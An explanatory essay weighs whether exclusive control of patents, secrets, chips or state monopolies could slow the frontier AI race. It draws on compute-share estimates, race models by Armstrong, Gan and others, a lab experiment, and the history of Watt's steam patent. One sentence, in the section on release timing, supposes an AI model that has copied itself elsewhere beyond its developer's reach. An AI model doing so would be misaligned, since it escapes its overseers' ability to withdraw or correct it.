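# Can exclusive control of a breakthrough slow an AI race, and should it?

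## What exclusive control is and why it might slow a race

Exclusive control of a technology is the power of one holder or closed group to decide who may use the technology or an input it needs. Patents give inventors this power for a time. Firms also get it by keeping a secret or by being the only seller of a necessary part, and governments sometimes keep a technology for themselves. James Watt held exclusive control over an important kind of steam engine, the Wright brothers claimed it over aircraft, and the United States held it over the atomic bomb for four years.

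The idea has a new use in artificial intelligence. A few companies build the most capable general AI models, known as frontier AI. Many observers describe these companies as being in a race, meaning that the reward for arriving first is so large that rivals go faster and take more risk than they would if they all slowed together. Suppose one holder controlled something all of these companies need, such as a chip or a training method, and could refuse to share it. Would the others slow down, and would the holder use the time to make its own models safer?

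Exclusive control of a breakthrough might slow a race because, if the holder can keep rivals from the prize, they gain nothing by hurrying and may stop. With nobody close behind, the holder can then test for longer before it releases anything. The first developer's lead is the time by which it is ahead of the next, and this limits how long it can delay for safety work and still be first.

The same prize is also a reason exclusive control might not slow a race. Rivals who cannot get something valuable one way will look for another. They can invent around the restriction, which means reaching the same end by a method it does not cover. They can also take the work to places or firms the holder cannot reach, or wait. Even if exclusive control calms the race after somebody wins, it could make the race faster beforehand, because the prospect of getting that control is itself a prize, perhaps the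 biggest one on offer. Economists have modelled both effects, and the answer depends a good deal on what they assume.

### Four ways to hold a technology

A patent is a right, granted by a state, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, today for about 20 years from the date of the application. In exchange, the inventor publishes how the invention works in enough detail for a skilled person to repeat it. The most important part of a patent in a dispute is its claims, the numbered sentences that define what it covers. Rivals can usually invent around narrow claims, but broad ones can create a blocking patent, which stops others from using even their own improvements without the owner's permission. Courts put some limit on how broad claims can be. In the 1850s, the US Supreme Court refused Samuel Morse's claim to every use of electromagnetism to print characters at a distance,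 whatever the machinery, but upheld narrower claims on his telegraph.

The owner also has to sue to enforce the patent. The accused firm can reply that the patent office should never have granted it, and courts often invalidate weak patents, since the office usually heard only the applicant's side. But in the United States each party normally pays its own lawyers whoever wins, so a small firm may give in to a patent it could have beaten. A patent also has no force outside the territory where it was granted. Somebody who holds a patent only in France can't use it against a factory in Switzerland unless the factory's products enter France.

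Secrecy doesn't need a state to enforce it and has no expiry date. But it doesn't protect against a rival who finds the same thing independently or hires someone who knows it. It may also be a poor way to slow a race. Rivals can read a patent to learn what they may not do, but with a secret they have to guess how far ahead the leader is, and fear may make them hurry.

Control of a scarce input works even on rivals who know exactly how to do the work. A developer who has read every paper on training AI models still can't train one without compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that training requires. This control lasts until somebody makes a substitute, and it slows rivals only if the holder is willing to turn customers away. The Dutch company ASML is the only manufacturer of EUV lithography machines, which print the fine patterns on modern AI chips, but it is trying to sell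 more of them. According to The Decoder's *The company with a monopoly on AI's most critical machine*, ASML aims to build at least 60 standard EUV machines in 2026, 36 percent more than in 2025, and its chief executive does not want the company to become a bottleneck for customers.

Under a state monopoly, a government reserves the work for itself or a firm it chooses, and enforces this with criminal law. This is probably the strongest form of control within a country. It doesn't bind other countries, so governments tend to add secrecy and control of materials, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Governments often combine forms of control. For example, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China use government power over an input that private companies make.

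### Slower, elsewhere, or safer

When people say that exclusive control slowed a technology, they may mean that the whole world learned less each year, or only that people within the holder's reach did less. Suppose a country has 100 engineers working on some machine, a patent owner there refuses all licences, and 30 of the engineers leave for a country where the patent has no force. The number of engineers working on the machine at home falls by 30%, but worldwide progress may not have slowed at all. This relocation can also happen without anyone crossing a border, when engineers switch to a method that the patent does not cover.

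A holder can also slow everybody except itself. If the leading lab keeps its pace while the others fall back, its lead grows, but the most dangerous models arrive on the same date as before. If a lab's lead grows from six months to eighteen because its rivals lose access to chips, it could use the extra year for testing, but it could also train a bigger model, or raise its prices and do little else. Exclusive control gives the holder no particular reason to choose safety, so showing that safety improved requires evidence of actual safety work as well as evidence that rivals slowed down.

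Exclusive control can also improve safety without slowing the race. The holder can license everyone who asks but prohibit certain uses, an approach some owners of gene-editing patents have tried.

Exclusive control also gives its holder power over others. A holder that can make every rival wait can also set prices, pick its customers and favour its friends, and the rivals it holds back are the ones that might otherwise have kept it in check. When this power ends depends on the form of control. A patent expires on a known date, but a secret or control of an input has no set end, and a state monopoly lasts until the government gives it up or another country catches up. People who mostly fear accidents will tend to favour a long lead if the lab that has it is careful, while people who mostly fear misuse by the leader will see the lead itself as the danger, which better testing does not address.

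### How concentrated frontier AI is at the end of 2026

Nobody has exclusive control of frontier models today. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of the top developers used in December 2025, in Nvidia H100 equivalents. The middle estimates are about 1.7 million for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. The uncertainty is large (DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million), so it is unclear whether OpenAI or DeepMind used more, and the order may have changed since. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

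The developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are behind these labs. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by taking an open model's score and counting back to the day a publicly available proprietary model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led his comparison with 368 points. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337, which an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

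Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average of four months in the first part of 2026, and six to seven months for skill at cyberattack and defence. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers cannot tune a model to questions they have never seen. Raschka points out that labs may reach a score internally well before they release anything, which would make all of these gaps underestimates.

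Even so, the leader has little time to spare. Its public lead over its nearest rival can be no longer than its lead over the best open-weight model, which is about three months by Raschka's measure, and it may be shorter because another closed lab may be closer. *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a report by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. According to the report, leading open models also cost about a tenth as much as their closed rivals in some uses.

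Control is tighter among the companies that supply the labs:

- Nvidia accounted for about 65.5 percent of the AI computing power that the main chip suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, by the count in Voronoi's *Ranked*. Google was second with a little over a fifth, and it has been growing fast: Epoch AI finds that shipments of Google's TPU chips by its partner Broadcom doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026.
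- The Taiwanese company TSMC took 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and China's SMIC 5.4.
- Three firms share the market for high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in order to get at their data quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50 percent, Samsung 33 and Micron 18 for the same quarter. A year earlier SK Hynix had 64 percent and Samsung only 15.
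- Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, as Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports.

ASML is the only one of these suppliers with no competitor, and the memory figures show how quickly a large share can shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI compute, and Google rents some of it to Anthropic, one of its main competitors. SpaceX, which has its own frontier lab, rents capacity to both of them. So some of the companies best placed to withhold compute from a rival are renting it to that rival instead.

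By the same estimates, Chinese companies have just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute, yet a Chinese company made the open-weight model that is three months behind. The 5 percent excludes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad, which may be part of the explanation. Even so, the short lag is a reason to doubt that a small share of an input must mean a long delay.

Concentration could still increase a good deal without a patent or government order. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that a crash like the railroads' could let the dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The labs could also become a closed group if they agreed to the 2026 proposals for a slower common pace.

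### What a historical case can prove

People have controlled, or tried to control, steam engines, aircraft, synthetic dyes, telephones, atomic bombs and gene editing. It is hard to tell from these cases how control affected progress, because we can't observe what would have happened without it. For example, if steam engines improved faster after Watt's patent ended in 1800, the cause may have been the end of the patent, better metalworking, or more mines that needed pumping.

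As partial substitutes, historians and economists can compare the years before and after a patent ended, or a country where it was in force with one where it was not. Relocation distorts the comparison between countries. If the country with the patent starts with the 100 engineers from the earlier example, the other country also has 100, and 30 move from the first to the second, the countries end up with 70 and 130. A researcher who assumes the second country shows what would have happened without the patent will conclude that the patent eliminated the work of 60 engineers, even though the two countries still have 200 in total.

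The well-known cases are also unrepresentative. People remember the Wright brothers' patent because the lawsuits were bitter and the airplane was remarkable. Thousands of other patents expired unnoticed, and historians have little to write about when an owner licenses everyone on easy terms. Successful restraint is even harder to see. Edward Teller, the physicist behind the American hydrogen bomb, proposed a ten-gigaton weapon, more than 600,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it and few people have heard of it.

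The speed of a race can be measured in several ways. One measure is follow-on innovation, the later inventions that build on an earlier one. Economists often count the patents that cite the earlier invention, but this misses whatever firms keep secret. Another measure is the performance of the best machine, and a third is how many people have one. These can change at different rates. For example, the best engine might not improve for twenty years while the number of engines grows tenfold. Estimates of the open-weight gap also vary with the measure, from three to ten months depending on which tests the researchers chose.

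One clear case is still enough to refute a claim that exclusive control always slows a field, or that it never does. Cases also show how rivals got past exclusive control and how long they took, which is hard to work out from first principles. They are much less useful for estimating odds or rates for AI. A general-purpose technology such as steam power is a closer match for AI than a dye is, because many industries use it and it keeps improving and prompting further inventions, but the timescales still differ. Watt's patent lasted 31 years. Today a patent application normally stays unpublished for 18 months, which is longer than any of the estimates of how far open-weight models are behind. Waiting for a patent to lapse made some sense for an engine builder in the 1790s, but an AI developer who waited that long would be out of business, so it has much more reason to look for a way around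 the patent.

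## What economic models say about monopoly, rivalry and speed

Lawyers and economists have long argued over whether a new technology does better with one owner or many rivals. The best-known case for one owner comes from the legal scholar Edmund Kitch, who in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System* (1977) compared patents to mineral claims in the American West. A prospector who found traces of ore on public land could claim the exclusive right to dig there before anyone knew whether the mine would be profitable. Kitch thought early patents with broad claims work the same way. Xerography became patentable in 1937, when its inventor could make only poor copies, and the first commercial product came in 1950. In between, other firms had little reason to invest in improving the process without first making a deal with the patent's owner, so the owner could coordinate the work.

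Kitch argued that firms waste effort when a breakthrough has no owner. A firm can explore an idea in secret and find that it fails, and the next firm, not knowing this, then makes the same mistake. He also took up a point from the economist Yoram Barzel, who compared inventing to fishing in waters that nobody owns. Each crew hurries to catch the fish before the others do, and the stock runs down too fast, whereas an owner could wait.

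Merges and Nelson argued in *On the Complex Economics of Patent Scope* (1990) that in many industries, competition to improve a technology is worth more than coordination by its owner. Their clearest evidence is Thomas Edison's 1880 patent on light bulbs with a carbon filament. For about a decade competitors sold bulbs anyway, and several improved theirs faster than Edison did. In 1891 a court upheld the patent. Edison's company, soon to become part of General Electric, shut down several competitors with injunctions, and its market share rose from 40 to 75 percent. Twenty-six firms entered the industry in 1892 but only eight in 1894, and bulb design improved more slowly until the patent ended. In England, where Edison's side had an even stronger position, filaments hardly improved between 1886 and 1893. In arc lighting, by contrast, a court ruled that a competitor's design did not infringe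 the main patent, and at one time nearly fifty firms made the equipment.

Merges and Nelson also found little sign of the coordination that Kitch expected. The holders of the Selden patent on the automobile licensed anyone who would pay, but they did nothing to organise the development of cars. In radio, the Marconi company's patent on a vacuum tube blocked Lee De Forest's much better tube. Neither side would license the other, and for a time nobody used De Forest's version.

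The lighting comparison suggests that a broad patent can slow a technology down, although bulbs may have had fewer easy improvements left by 1891 than arc lamps did. Merges and Nelson considered this slowing harmful, but someone who wants to delay a dangerous technology would welcome it. Kitch's critics therefore offer better support for the idea that exclusive control slows a technology than Kitch himself, who denied that it must reduce output. The history they describe gives less support to the hope that the holder will use the time well, since the Edison companies spent much of theirs eliminating competitors.

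### The race to get the monopoly

Before anyone has the patent, though, the prospect of exclusive control gives everyone a reason to hurry, as Kitch himself described. Patent offices favour the first to file and require only a version that works, so a firm that stops to perfect its invention may lose the right to use its own discovery. Firms with similar resources often reach the same invention at about the same time, so each has to fear coming second. Merges and Nelson expected such races especially where a new scientific result gives everyone the same target and the first to reach it might get a broad patent.

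If five firms can all use a technology and each earn 20 from it, arriving first is worth little. If the first to arrive can exclude the others, it earns the whole 100 and they earn nothing, so each firm has a much stronger reason to race. Whether stronger control lowers the total risk therefore depends on whether the race is more dangerous than the period after it. This is a serious problem for AI because the labs may take their biggest risks while they are still trying to get ahead.

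Unlike a race for a secret or for control of the chips, a patent race has a built-in limit, because the earlier firms file, the sooner the winner's monopoly ends.

A government could also sell the monopoly in advance instead of letting firms race for it. Barzel suggested auctions, but Kitch rejected them because officials would have to define inventions that did not exist yet. Abramowicz, in *The Uneasy Case for Patent Races over Auctions*, proposed auctioning the rights to a whole field, perhaps to the bidder who commits the most money to research or promises the lowest price. Choosing the bidder who commits the most to research would probably speed the field up, though a government could in principle ask for bids in safety work instead. The government would also need the power to keep everyone else out of the field, and no government has that power over AI worldwide.

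### How rivalry turns into risk

The patent debate is about how to get more progress, on the assumption that progress is good. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) adds the possibility that the winner causes a disaster. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

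A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't care which of them succeeds if e is 0, but consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth e times the safety level, where e measures hostility between teams. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams produce a disaster half the time and five teams 80 percent of the time, while a single team chooses full safety. If e falls to 0.5, two teams also choose full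 safety, but five teams still produce a disaster 60 percent of the time. Making rivals less hostile can therefore reduce the risk as much as removing one of them.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2. If exclusive control widened its lead to 0.6, its safety level would rise to 0.6. Supporters of a protected lead have this benefit in mind, but the model assumes that the leader can use its lead only to increase safety.

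Knowing who is ahead also raises the risk, because close rivals know they are close and cut more corners. With two teams and μ and e at 1, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five then lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent.

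The race model by Armstrong and his co-authors leaves out when AI arrives, so it cannot show whether fewer teams would delay it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which firms divide scarce resources between building artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner and making it safer. AGI means AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. In this model, if a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the firms together put more of it into speed and less into safety, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

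Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but the effect on risk also depends on the number of firms. Below a critical number, extra resources lower the risk when AGI arrives, because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed, and above that number they raise it. This complicates the case for controlling an input such as chips, because if only a few firms are racing, cutting their supply could delay AGI but make it more dangerous when it arrives. Dziuda, quoted by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago, favours limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

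Above the critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. A firm that drops out would still suffer if a rival caused a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. This could explain why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while spending billions to build it. A simpler explanation is that they think their own company will be more careful than the others.

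### What a month of delay has to be worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a quantitative model of the race during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its compute to use for making models more capable. A faster lab reaches the end sooner but with less accumulated safety knowledge, and a catastrophe caused by any lab destroys the value of every lab.

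Gan measures danger by cumulative hazard, which adds up the risk in each month. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives a total of 0.12, or about an 11 percent chance of catastrophe. Let V be the amount by which cumulative hazard falls if the whole industry takes one month longer. A lab is willing to accept another month only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π = Π/(Π + NB).

The symbols are:

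- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its payoff that a lab loses by getting it a month later. Gan uses 0.25 percent.
- κ measures how much arriving early helps a lab win the market. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^κ, where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. At Gan's value of 0.075, a year's head start multiplies the odds by about 2.5.
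- Π is the prize for the lab that wins commercial leadership.
- B is what each lab is worth at the end whether it wins or not.
- π is the prize as a share of the whole industry's value.

The formula follows from one lab's choice of whether to slow down. If that lab alone slows by a month, the industry avoids only V/N of hazard. The lab loses r from the delay and κ(N − 1)π/N from lower odds of winning the prize. It slows down if V/N is at least the sum of those losses, and multiplying both sides by N gives the condition above.

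With Π = 3B, the required fall in hazard rises steeply with the number of labs:

| Labs (N) | Prize share π | Nr, % a month | κ(N − 1)π, % a month | Hazard a month of delay must remove, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 |

In one model, three racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, finish the takeoff period in 18 months and have a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. With two labs, the period lasts about 28 months and the chance is 53 percent. If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance is 6 percent.

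A single lab with no rivals would face the same 0.25 percent hurdle as labs under a common rule, so the model treats a monopoly and a binding agreement as equally good ways to slow down. It does not measure which of them leaves more power in one place. Under the common rule, labs nearly stop capability research, putting 0.06 percent of their compute into it. If the rule could delay the end by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 47 percent.

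In Gan's model, the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of the 8.3 points in the three-lab hurdle. If arriving early did not help a lab win, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent, even though each lab still ignored most of the danger it created for others. If the contest remained but each lab counted all of the danger from its own research, the chance would be 33 percent. Because the two causes multiply each other, the share attributed to each depends on which is removed first. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule.

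Gan disagrees with Bueno de Mesquita's team about what one careful lab can achieve. According to the Harris School's account of the team's paper, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's main case, when one of three labs cuts research to the share of compute that a common rule would set, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent, and this drop is about a quarter of what a rule for all three labs would bring.

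### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 75 percent risk and the 18-month takeoff from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, and then chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. The model therefore assumes that three labs would run a 75 percent risk, and shows what would follow for two labs, or for a common rule, if that were so.

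When Gan refits the model with a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the case for restraint is weaker but still holds. Racing labs accept a month of delay only if it removes at least 1.7 percent of the hazard. That threshold is about seven times the one under the common rule, down from 33 times in the earlier fit. The common rule lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. The contest explains 44 percent of the gap on average, so most of the gap comes from labs ignoring the danger they impose on one another.

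If the full-speed risk is below about 12 percent, no value of κ makes the labs choose the research share that Gan assumed. He cites surveys in which AI researchers' median risk estimates are 5 to 10 percent. Those surveys do not ask about a full-speed takeoff, which should be riskier, but many researchers may still put the full-speed risk too low for his numbers to apply.

Delay helps in this model only because safety knowledge keeps growing while capability is held back. Without that growth, a slower takeoff would only add months of exposure, and even labs under a common rule would not slow down. Gan fixes safety research at 5 percent of compute. When he raises it to 25 percent for every lab, racing labs put all their remaining compute into capability research, and the risk falls only to 54 percent. For the same reason, he expects little slowing from the White House Accord of September 2026,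 which covers safety controls and audits but not speed.

For the question of exclusive control, the model's biggest omission is foreign rivals. Gan changes the number of labs by assumption, without modeling how a lab is removed, so a lab that had only moved abroad would count as gone. The model also holds each remaining lab's compute fixed when a rival disappears, but a real monopolist might take over the rival's chips and go faster.

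### Sharing everything instead

In the same model, openness can also calm a race, without exclusive control. Suppose every lab publishes its capability findings in full as soon as it has them. All the labs then work from one shared frontier, so none can get ahead, and speed does not improve any lab's odds of winning the prize. Each lab's research also changes the hazard and the arrival date for everyone in the same proportion, so each lab weighs the whole danger against its own impatience. The hurdle drops to r, exactly as under a common rule.

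In Gan's model, the race ends if one lab owns everything or if nobody can own anything. It continues between these extremes, when several labs each have a chance of getting ahead. Armstrong and his colleagues' warning about information is consistent with this. In their model, teams learn how close their rivals are but cannot use what the rivals know, so the information gives them a reason to worry without helping them catch up.

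Real sharing falls well short of the ideal. A lab that publishes three months late keeps its head start for those three months, which at Gan's value of κ improves its odds against a rival by about 25 percent. Labs can also keep their best findings private, and the findings they do publish reach foreign developers, who may publish nothing in return. Today's open-weight releases are at best a weak form of sharing, since a developer can release a finished model without disclosing how it was trained.

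A race may also stop without a monopoly or open sharing. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that can each go at any speed from a complete pause to a full race, while a safety threshold rises over time. The danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has gone past the threshold. When the hazard is low, the firms race. When it is high, only pacing is stable. In between, both are stable, so equally dangerous technologies could lead to either a race or restraint, depending on what each firm expects its rival to do. Faster safety progress favours pacing, but even very fast progress does not rule out a race.

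### Releasing too early, and waiting for someone else

Labs also compete over when to release a model they have already built. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release an AI system now or test it privately before deciding. The system may be unsafe, and releasing it reveals whether it is. The first firm to release gets a larger share of the market. If private tests are good, the two firms would earn more in total if both waited, but each may release early for fear of losing that share. Sometimes a firm releases early only because it expects its rival to do the same. Choi and his co-authors call this a race to the bottom driven by fear of missing out.

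Rivalry can instead delay release when private tests are poor and the two systems are very similar. Each firm can then learn almost everything it needs to know about its own system from the other's release. Each would prefer the other to go first and bear any damage, so one or both may hold back even when their joint profit would be higher if both released. Competition can therefore cause too much delay as well as too little, although this kind of delay may be acceptable for the public when the product is dangerous.

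A monopolist has no rivals to beat or learn from, but it may still release too early. Choi and his colleagues find that its timing matches the public interest only when two ratios are equal: the harm that falls on others divided by the harm the firm must pay for, and the benefit to consumers divided by the firm's profit. For example, suppose an accident causes 100 of harm and the firm pays for 20 of it, while a safe release gives consumers 40 and the firm 10. Both ratios are 4, so the firm bears one fifth of the harm and gets one fifth of the benefit, and it chooses the right time to release. If the firm has to pay for only 10 of the 100, the first ratio rises to 9 and the firm has too little reason to wait. Making the firm liable for more of the harm can fix this, but removing its rivals does not.

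The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system after one period and prevent further harm. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty chatbot, but much less so for an AI model that has copied itself elsewhere or whose weights anyone can download.

### Races in the laboratory

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race, using 338 participants recruited online and matched in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved them one and a half steps and earned them 1.4 more points that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points.

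A player who won the race could still lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. With the maximum at 60 percent, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of ending with nothing. Players who lost the race did not face this risk.

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they found no significant difference. A separate measure of each person's appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. Unsafe play was associated with the rival's last move. When the players were level and a player's own last choice had been Safe, the odds of that player choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last move had been Unsafe.

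The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Players who had just chosen Unsafe were no more likely to switch to Safe when they were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they say the patterns do not establish causes. So the experiment offers some evidence that rivals copy each other's risk-taking, but weaker evidence that a lead makes people careful.

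Every race in this experiment had two players, so it could not test whether removing a rival calms the others. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of players from two to five, but the players were AI language models. In the larger races, the effect of adding competitors differed from one model to the next. Some models could recite the rules but lost track of the state of the race, so it is hard to interpret their moves as strategy.

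## James Watt's steam engine patent, 1769 to 1800

Critics of broad patents often cite James Watt's steam engine patent as their main example. High-pressure steam, which later drove railways and ships, came into use only after his patent ended in 1800. Historians still disagree about whether the patent caused the delay.

### The separate condenser

When Watt began his work, most steam engines pumped water out of mines, using a design that the ironmonger Thomas Newcomen introduced in 1712. *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (Nuvolari, 2004) describes how it worked. Steam from a boiler filled a large cylinder, and a jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure pushed a piston down into the vacuum, and the piston pulled up the pump rods at the other end of a beam. The engine was safe and reliable, but the cold water cooled the cylinder at every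 stroke. Much of the next charge of steam went into reheating the cylinder, which wasted coal.

While repairing a model of Newcomen's engine, Watt, who made scientific instruments at the University of Glasgow, found a trade-off that small adjustments could not remove. A hot cylinder saved fuel, but some of the cooling water boiled and spoiled the vacuum. Cooling the cylinder enough for a good vacuum wasted fuel. In 1765 he thought of condensing the steam in a second vessel, the separate condenser, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot.

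Engineers compared engines by their duty, the number of pounds of water an engine could lift one foot on one bushel of coal. In 1769 the average Newcomen engine had a duty of about 5.6 million. John Smeaton reached 9.45 million in 1772 by varying one part of the engine at a time until he found the best proportions. Watt's engine had a duty of 18 million at first and 26 million once he had settled the design, which did the same work as Smeaton's engine on well under half the coal.

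Watt obtained his patent in January 1769, seven years before his first full-size engines ran. On the advice of friends, he described general principles rather than a particular machine. Nuvolari reads the patent as covering every engine that had a separate condenser or used steam, instead of the atmosphere, to push the piston. The engineer Joseph Bramah complained that Watt had patented whatever he might invent in future. Nuvolari thinks it more likely that Watt was vague because he had not finished the invention.

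Watt's first backer stopped paying for the experiments when his firm went bankrupt in 1773, and the Birmingham industrialist Matthew Boulton took his place. Boulton hesitated to pay for a proper works while the patent had only eight years left, according to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *Capital and Labour*. In 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800.

### Fees and lawsuits

Boulton and Watt mainly sold permission to use the engine. They supplied drawings, supervised the building work and provided a few difficult parts at cost, while the customer bought everything else. Their profit came from an annual fee equal to a third of the money the customer saved on fuel compared with a Newcomen engine. A mine that needed 900 bushels of coal a month with a Newcomen engine and 300 with Watt's, for example, would save 600 bushels a month and owe Boulton and Watt the price of 200.

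Their first important customers were the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, where coal was expensive because it came from Wales by sea. The mine owners liked the terms at first but grew to resent them. Fees were highest in winter, when the engines had the most water to pump and the mines produced the least. Owners also learned how much they owed only when payment was due.

Cornish engineers also wanted to improve the engine. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower patented a compound engine, in which steam pushed a piston in a small cylinder and then expanded into a larger one. He later found that it worked much better with a separate condenser, which he could not add without infringing Watt's patent. He asked Parliament to extend his patent so that he could profit from it after Watt's had ended. Boulton and Watt, who had asked for an extension themselves in 1775, opposed his request, and he withdrew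 it.

Edward Bull, who had once put up engines for Boulton and Watt, began building simplified copies for Cornish mines. Boulton and Watt sued him in 1793. Bull replied that the patent was invalid because Watt had never properly described his invention, and the courts did not finally settle the question in Watt's favour until 1799. Boulton and Watt also won a case against Hornblower's brother Jabez. They then sent injunctions to the other users of unlicensed engines, who all agreed to pay. For most of the patent's term, though, nobody could be sure how much of it a court would uphold.

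### Did Watt delay the industrial revolution?

In *James Watt*, an excerpt from their 2008 book *Against Intellectual Monopoly*, the economists Boldrin and Levine ask whether Watt's use of the law set back the industrial revolution by a decade or two. Another version of the text, on the Finnish Pirate Party's wiki, says that it did.

Boldrin and Levine estimate that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year under the patent and more than 4,000 a year in the three decades after it expired. They say fuel efficiency changed little under the patent but rose fivefold between 1810 and 1835. They also think the patent delayed high-pressure engines by about 16 years. William Murdoch, an employee of Boulton and Watt, made a high-pressure engine in the early 1780s, but his employers stopped him from developing it.

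The horsepower figures are weaker evidence than they look, because growth was about 5 percent a year both before and after the patent expired in 1800. Boldrin and Levine's notes give a total of about 5,000 horsepower in 1760 and 35,000 in 1800, and their rate for the following years implies roughly 165,000 in 1830. The efficiency figures start from a low point, because some Cornish engines were running very badly by 1810. Murdoch was an employee, and an employer can often stop an employee's project without a patent.

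Even if Watt delayed the steam engine by 16 years, he could have delayed the industrial revolution by much less. Nuvolari points out in *Data for engineering design* that animals, wind and water still supplied most of the economy's power in the early nineteenth century.

The smaller claim, that the patent slowed improvements to the steam engine, has better support. Boldrin and Levine quote the economist Frederic Scherer, who generally favours patents but concluded that Boulton and Watt held back improvements by refusing to license other engine makers. Nuvolari agrees in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (2001) that the patent did a lot of harm to innovation in steam.

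Bottomley (2021) disagrees in *Did James Watt's Patent(s) Really Delay the Industrial Revolution?* Using new archival material, he concludes that Boulton and Watt were reluctant to go to court and were eventually willing to license their technology. Both sides may be partly right, because a licence to use an engine is different from a licence to redesign it. A mine could have a Watt engine if it paid the fee, but this did not help Hornblower, who wanted to combine the condenser with his own engine. A patent owner who seldom sues can also deter investors, who have to decide whether to invest before they know how a court would rule.

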